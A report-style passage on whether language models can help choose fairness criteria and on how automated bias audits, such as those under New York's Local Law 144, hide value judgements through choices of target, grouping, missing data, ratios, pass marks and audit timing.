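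In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) adds an argument from impartiality. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race or talents, but nobody can really forget these things. A language model has no class or race, and its training texts describe many people's lives, so Neuman suggests it might offer a "view from everywhere".

Neuman also gives reasons to doubt that a language model would choose impartially. Wealthy, educated and English-speaking people produce far more text than others. An answer that sounds impartial could come from an average of the training texts, from the habits of lawyers and journalists, or from later training that rewards inclusive language. Neuman proposes testing the model by describing invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and then giving the same facts about familiar groups. If the answer changed,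 the model would be responding to the labels.

None of these studies compared how models and officials choose a fairness criterion. Such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could write 50 cases like Amsterdam's, each in three wordings, and give them to current models and working officials. They could then count how often each group changed its choice with the wording, overlooked a doubtful label or picked a criterion that no expert would defend. Current models might well do better than the officials on all three.

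Even then, a city should consider that officials in different cities make different mistakes, while cities that all asked the same model would make the same ones. Han and colleagues warn that many systems with one strict rule could refuse the same allocations everywhere. Using several models may not help much, since Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of model hardly affected which values prevailed.

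A good result in such a test would show that the model is competent, which would give Amsterdam's council a strong reason to ask for its advice, as it might consult a good statistician. But competence would not give either of them the authority to bind residents. Neuman, who is more hopeful about models than most, agrees that they "cannot legitimate a distribution simply by recommending it".

A city such as Amsterdam that installed a pipeline like Parziale and colleagues' would be governing its residents partly by the rules of two American companies, which can change those rules without consulting the city or its residents.

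### Offering options instead of an answer

A model could instead list the reasonable criteria, explain what each would do, and leave the choice to people. This suits the finding that people disagree, because a list can show the spread of views that a single recommendation hides. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers, and one learned to give the most common answer instead of reproducing that spread.

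The difficulty then is deciding which options belong on the list. For Amsterdam, a language model might list the false positive share, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, and describe each fairly. It would leave out the Participation Council's preference for no predictive model at all, which could be hard to notice because a list of three careful options looks complete.

The companies' tests for political bias depend on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI's grader penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so somebody must first decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves some out. Both companies need such a limit, because otherwise their chatbots would have to give equal space to the view that some races deserve fewer rights. Neuman thinks no neutral rule can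 determine which voices count and how much.

A language model can do some of the sorting without controversy. It can drop an option if another is better in every respect that anyone cares about, as System A+ is better than System A at the hiring firm. It can also mark options that a court would probably strike down. Whether to include "use no model" is more open to dispute, because it depends on how broad the council thinks its choice is.

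The way a list presents its options also affects the choice. When Hosseini and Khanna told models how many people had favoured each division, the models' most frequent choice changed significantly. Officials might be swayed just as easily by a note that most cities use a certain criterion.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that the side "would recognize and support". A city could check whether the list meets this standard by showing it to the people concerned before anyone chooses from it. Northpointe could say whether the list stated the case for predictive parity properly, ProPublica could do the same for equal error rates, and a group like the Participation Council could add the option the model had left out. This would take a few weeks and would need people on every side willing to read the draft. The council would still have to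 decide what to do when one group wanted another's option removed.

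## How automated audits hide value judgements

Suppose a city council has heard every side and settled on a fairness criterion, and an engineer now has to write a program that checks the city's system against it every month. The program can't run until someone has decided which outcome the system should predict, which groups to compare, what to do about people whose group nobody recorded, and several other things. The engineer may make these choices in an afternoon, but a different choice can turn a fail into a pass. A value judgement that enters a system or an audit through a technical choice is called an embedded judgement. Seven are common:

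| Technical choice | Options someone could defend | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict what a patient will cost, or how ill the patient is | What the programme is for |
| Groups | Compare women with men, or older women with older men | Whose disadvantage deserves attention |
| Missing data | Leave out people of unknown race, or allow for the worst case | Who should bear the risk of not knowing |
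| Difference or ratio | Subtract one selection rate from another, or divide them | Whether the number of people affected matters more than their relative chances |
| Pass mark | Accept a ratio of 0.8, or insist on 0.9 | How much inequality is tolerable |
| Level of aggregation | Test all jobs together, or each job separately | Whether an advantage in one job makes up for a disadvantage in another |
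| Date | Rely on last year's test, or test again | How old the evidence may be |

### A model that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted health costs, which stood in for medical need. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes what researchers found when they examined the algorithm in 2019. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

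An accurate model can rank equally sick patients differently. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe one real model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. The first will cost $9,000 next year, and the second will cost $5,000 because they live far from a clinic and get less treatment. A model that predicts both figures exactly will rank the first patient higher, and an audit that compares predicted costs with actual costs will find no error.

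An insurer that wants to prevent expensive hospital stays has some reason to use cost as the target. If it chooses need instead, it must still decide whether need means the number of illnesses a patient has, the risk of death or how much extra care would help. An audit program that has only a column of costs cannot flag any of these choices.

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, tests the system against that target and publishes the result with the authority of an audit. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to state who chose the objective, which alternatives that person considered and what would happen without automation.

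### New York's Local Law 144

New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software when its hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. The law lets an employer use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules.

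DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

The hypothetical hiring firm, whose ratio is 0.64, could publish that figure and keep using its software, because the law sets no minimum. But the law's use of this ratio is still a choice between fairness criteria, because the ratio compares selection rates, as demographic parity does.

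If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it. The impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 and they are all men.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Software can do some of this work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their audit company, Eticas, built to run the required tests. They ran into problems with the reliability of the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself, and automating the tests reproduces any flaws in how they are defined.

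Employers decide whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 34% and the score and the test 33% each, so the law doesn't apply.

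For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and some may have disliked the result and withheld it. "Null compliance" means that outsiders can count the employers who comply but cannot identify those who don't.

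The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients had a financial motive to withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

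Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", and DCWP agreed to most of the recommended changes.

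### Small groups and missing people

Local Law 144 requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. An employer could publish perfect ratios while its software rejected everyone over 50. Amsterdam left a similar gap when it corrected its welfare model only for nationality.

In a very small group, one selection can change the ratio considerably. In a worked example in DCWP's rule, an employer selects 52.2% of white men but only 7 of 17 Native American women. The women's selection rate is 0.79 times the men's, the only ratio in the example below 0.8. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one, since these women make up 0.7%. The auditor must still publish the group's size, its selection rate and a reason for the omission.

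Publishing the ratio for a very small group could start a dispute over one person's application, but omitting it means that nobody calculates it, however badly employers treat the group. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these ratios were for indigenous groups.

The same worked example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The employer selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. If 50 of the 250 were also Black, the ratio would be 0.75 if the employer had rejected them all and 0.97 if it had selected them all. By leaving them out, the auditor in effect assumes that they fared like everyone else. The rule requires the auditor to state how many people are missing, but not how much including them could change the result.

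*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published under the law, which took hundreds of hours to find. It concludes that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once missing data is taken into account. This doesn't prove any violation, but it means that a pass may depend on people the auditor knows nothing about.

### Averages that cancel out

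Suppose a company hires for warehouse and finance jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. It selects 50 members of Group A for each kind, but 90 members of Group B for the warehouse and 10 for finance. Overall it selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the impact ratio is 1. In finance alone, Group B's ratio is 0.2. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote a large study of hiring software, gives a similar example in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, and says her team found roughly that pattern.

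*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games, and software from the vendor pymetrics used the results to recommend or reject them. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An audit of all positions combined would therefore have shown no cause for concern, and pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported that there was none.

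Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as American guidelines on hiring require. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data. Those positions had received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%. DCWP's worked example for New York pools the data of several employers, so an auditor who follows it could miss such adverse impact.

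This finer test also involves judgements. Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The correction reduces false accusations but misses more real cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to enforcement. Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove that an employer broke the law, whichever figure is used. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

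Public agencies have the same problem. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that searches a commercial database called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency put forward 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men for full-time jobs, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

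The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the overall figures concern hiring and the others concern the shortlist, an earlier stage. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the file. No ratio can reveal the exclusion of people who are not in the data.

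Opposite biases can also cancel out within a single model. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the group's overall selection rate looks equal to that of others. A second program can detect this by predicting people's group from the explanations of the model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the model is reaching its decisions differently for different groups. Whether that is unfair when the outcomes are equal is a separate value judgement.

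### Testing one model or the whole team

Hospitals are starting to use teams of language models that discuss a case before deciding. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested such teams on 120 real emergency cases. Five agents each judged how urgent a case was, discussed it for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers ran every case several times, changing only the patient's stated race.

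The study paired each of five models with four ways of organising the discussion. In all 20 combinations, the teams on average treated the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the white version. The gaps were small. The largest was 0.069 on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 up one level. But discussion never reversed the gap, and for each model, at least one form of discussion left the gap as large as before or widened it.

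Telling the final step to be fair did not help, and neither did removing every mention of race from its input, because the agents had already built the difference into their numbers. Each number looked reasonable for that patient, so nobody reading a single patient's file could have noticed anything wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running the complete system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions.

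This test also depends on a value judgement, that any difference between the versions is a fault. A hospital whose staff tended to underrate Black patients' symptoms might welcome a small bias in the other direction. To reduce the gap between versions, Wang and colleagues propose a team in which each agent receives a different version of the patient. This cut the gap by 67% to 94% in designs that brought all five agents' views together in every round, but it was not reliable in the one design that never brought them together. These percentages compare disagreement within the new team with differences between the old teams' final decisions, so they may not show a like-for-like improvement.

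### Differences, ratios and pass marks

Suppose a law firm selects 2% of men and 1% of women, while a supermarket selects 60% of men and 50% of women. If an auditor subtracts the selection rates, the law firm looks fairer, with a gap of 1 percentage point against the supermarket's 10. If the auditor divides them, the law firm looks less fair, with a ratio of 0.50 against 0.83, and only the supermarket would meet the four-fifths rule. If the auditor divides the *rejection* rates instead, the law firm looks fairer again, with a ratio of 0.99 against 0.80.

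If women were hired at the same rate as men, ten more women in every 1,000 would get a job at the law firm, and 100 more at the supermarket. Someone concerned with how many people lose out will prefer to measure the difference between the rates, while someone who objects to women having half the chance that men have will prefer the ratio. Reporting only one of these measures favours one view over the other, even if the programmer just used whichever measure the software library offered.

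The same disagreement matters in face recognition, where errors can be very rare. Suppose System X wrongly accepts a stranger's face 0.001% of the time in one group and 0.01% in another, while System Y does so 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. X has the worse ratio between groups, 10 to 1 against 2 to 1, but Y's percentage-point gap is about 11 times as large. A certifier who also looked at how often each system rejects the right person might reach a third verdict. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in such systems.

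Whether an agency passes the audit then depends on the limit set for this number. In Barcelona, women's shortlisting ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.829 for the best-paid ones. With a limit of 0.8, the agency fails for the first kind of job and passes for the second. It would fail for both at 0.85 and pass for both at 0.75. Nothing about Barcelona's labour market makes the American limit of 0.8 the right one there, and Galdón-Clavell treats it only as a benchmark.

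New York sets no pass mark, so employers with low ratios can keep using their tools, and applicants must work out for themselves what a ratio of 0.79 means. *Null Compliance* suggests that a better law could set a minimum, even an arbitrary one.

### Audits that go out of date

New York accepts an audit for a year, assuming the tool will not change much in that time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this assumption for language models that companies rent from a provider. The models received a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini ran the test on four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat it a year later.

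Three of the four models were no longer available. Google had shut one down, Mistral had retired another, and a hosting service had withdrawn a DeepSeek model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but it responded differently to the same prompts. In 2025 it had favoured founders from universities such as Harvard over those from universities such as Utah. A year later this preference was about a fifth smaller, and Facchini could not establish why.

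Every model tested with the original pitch showed the preference, including the successors of the retired models, though its size varied. In October 2026 Facchini tried six pitches on six models and found a statistically clear preference in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from one model. An old audit could therefore be right that a bias existed but wrong about its size. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, since a degree from an elite university may be relevant to an investor. The explanation of these results is tentative because Facchini developed most of the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data.

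Employers may not learn that their audit has expired. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one without changing the name, so an employer's records would still have shown the name of the model that the auditor had tested.

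Results can also change without any known change to the software. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, the halving alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio.

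Even frequent audits can misstate how much a fairness gap has changed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that compared an updated model with a frozen copy of the original on the same data. In some of their examples, the audits correctly showed that a gap had grown, but their 95% ranges often excluded the true size of the change.

### Fairness hacking

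Fairness hacking means searching for a metric, grouping or dataset that lets a system pass. Gerchick and colleagues call it "discrimination-hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant.

Software can search for an audit that a system passes. Five metrics, four ways of grouping people and three time periods give 60 possible audits, and a program can run them all in seconds. If a system had only a 10% chance of passing each one and the results were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be $1 - 0.9^{60}$, or 99.8%. Audits of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower. But even five independent attempts would give a 41% chance of a pass.

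The search can be honest. An engineer whose system fails a test will naturally check the code and may find that it put some applicants in the wrong category. Correcting that is good practice. But an engineer who checks only after a failure and stops once the system passes will remove the mistakes that hurt the system's results and leave those that help.

It is hard to know how common this is, because a successful search leaves only the audit that passed. The best evidence from New York concerns a cruder method, in which an employer commissions an ordinary audit and hides it if the result is bad. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

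### What people can inspect in an algorithm

Human decisions also hide the standards behind them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, defends algorithms on this basis. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. But the builders of an algorithm have to specify what it should predict and which data it should learn from. Outsiders can then examine those choices, change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. The paper adds that the precision of algorithms makes trade-offs between competing values easier to see. It argues that all these benefits depend on rules that require firms to keep records and let others inspect them.

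The health algorithm supports their case. Its designers had made cost the explicit target, so researchers could question that target and estimate the effect of a better one. Doctors who gave less attention to patients with low bills might never have mentioned cost.

Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its hiring models to see how they would have done if they had applied everywhere. Each would have received at least 52 recommendations. Human recruiters could not have judged those applicants for so many jobs, let alone exactly as they would have at the time. In an earlier study of hiring at 108 large American companies, researchers had to send out 83,000 invented applications and still could not show how the companies reached their decisions.

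New York's law also requires bias figures for the software, but no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers, so applicants can't compare the two. An applicant who avoids a tool with an impact ratio of 0.78 might face a recruiter whose ratio is 0.6. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it tested them alongside the model that was meant to replace them.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that removing software would remove hidden judgements, but a weaker defence of current audits, because the inspection often can't happen. TalentClue did not give its matching rules to Barcelona's agency or the auditor. The agency's own staff kept no record of their search terms, so the human part of the process was just as obscure. Bommasani and colleagues had access because pymetrics agreed to it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other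 companies from sharing data. Nobody can rerun a rented model after its provider has shut it down.

### Reporting every defensible result

One remedy is to run the audit under every choice that someone could reasonably defend and publish all the results. For the hiring firm, Group B's selection rate is 0.64 times Group A's and its precision is 0.63 times Group A's, while the two groups' true and false positive rates are equal. Any pass mark between 0.65 and 1 gives the same verdicts, so whether the firm passes depends on the criterion, and people should debate that rather than whether 0.8 is too strict. Software is well suited to running these audits, since seven choices with two options each give 128 combinations.

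The firm passes two of these four tests, but readers should not treat that as a score of 50%. If the auditor added accuracy, which is also equal for the two groups, the firm would pass three out of five. Averaging the results would again hide a judgement, because the average would depend on how many similar measures the auditor included. It is better to show which choices change the verdict and explain what each one assumes.

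Someone still has to decide which choices are defensible, and a company that decides this for itself can leave out any that would embarrass it. The method is also limited by the available data. An auditor can easily express a disparity as a ratio instead of a difference, but measuring patients' need for care instead of its cost requires a record of how ill they were.

Fixing the choices in advance, as a team can do with its answers to a decision tree, protects better against fairness hacking. A firm that had to register its metric, groups and time period could still pick a test it expected to pass, so a regulator or the people affected should have a say in the choice. If a registered plan turns out to be a mistake, the auditor should publish both the planned result and the corrected one.

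For small groups, Ferrara proposes stating the smallest gap that the data could reveal. An auditor with data on 17 applicants would then report that only a very large gap could have been detected, instead of reporting a pass or a fail. For rented models, Facchini wants every response to carry a record of the version that produced it, and wants a new audit whenever the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring between audits. She founded a company that sells audits, but her figures from Barcelona do show how much can change in five years.

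Most of these remedies depend on old results staying available. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers in New York were posting each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier figures. They also had to leave one report out of their study because it disappeared from its website before they had saved a copy. They recommend a central public archive.
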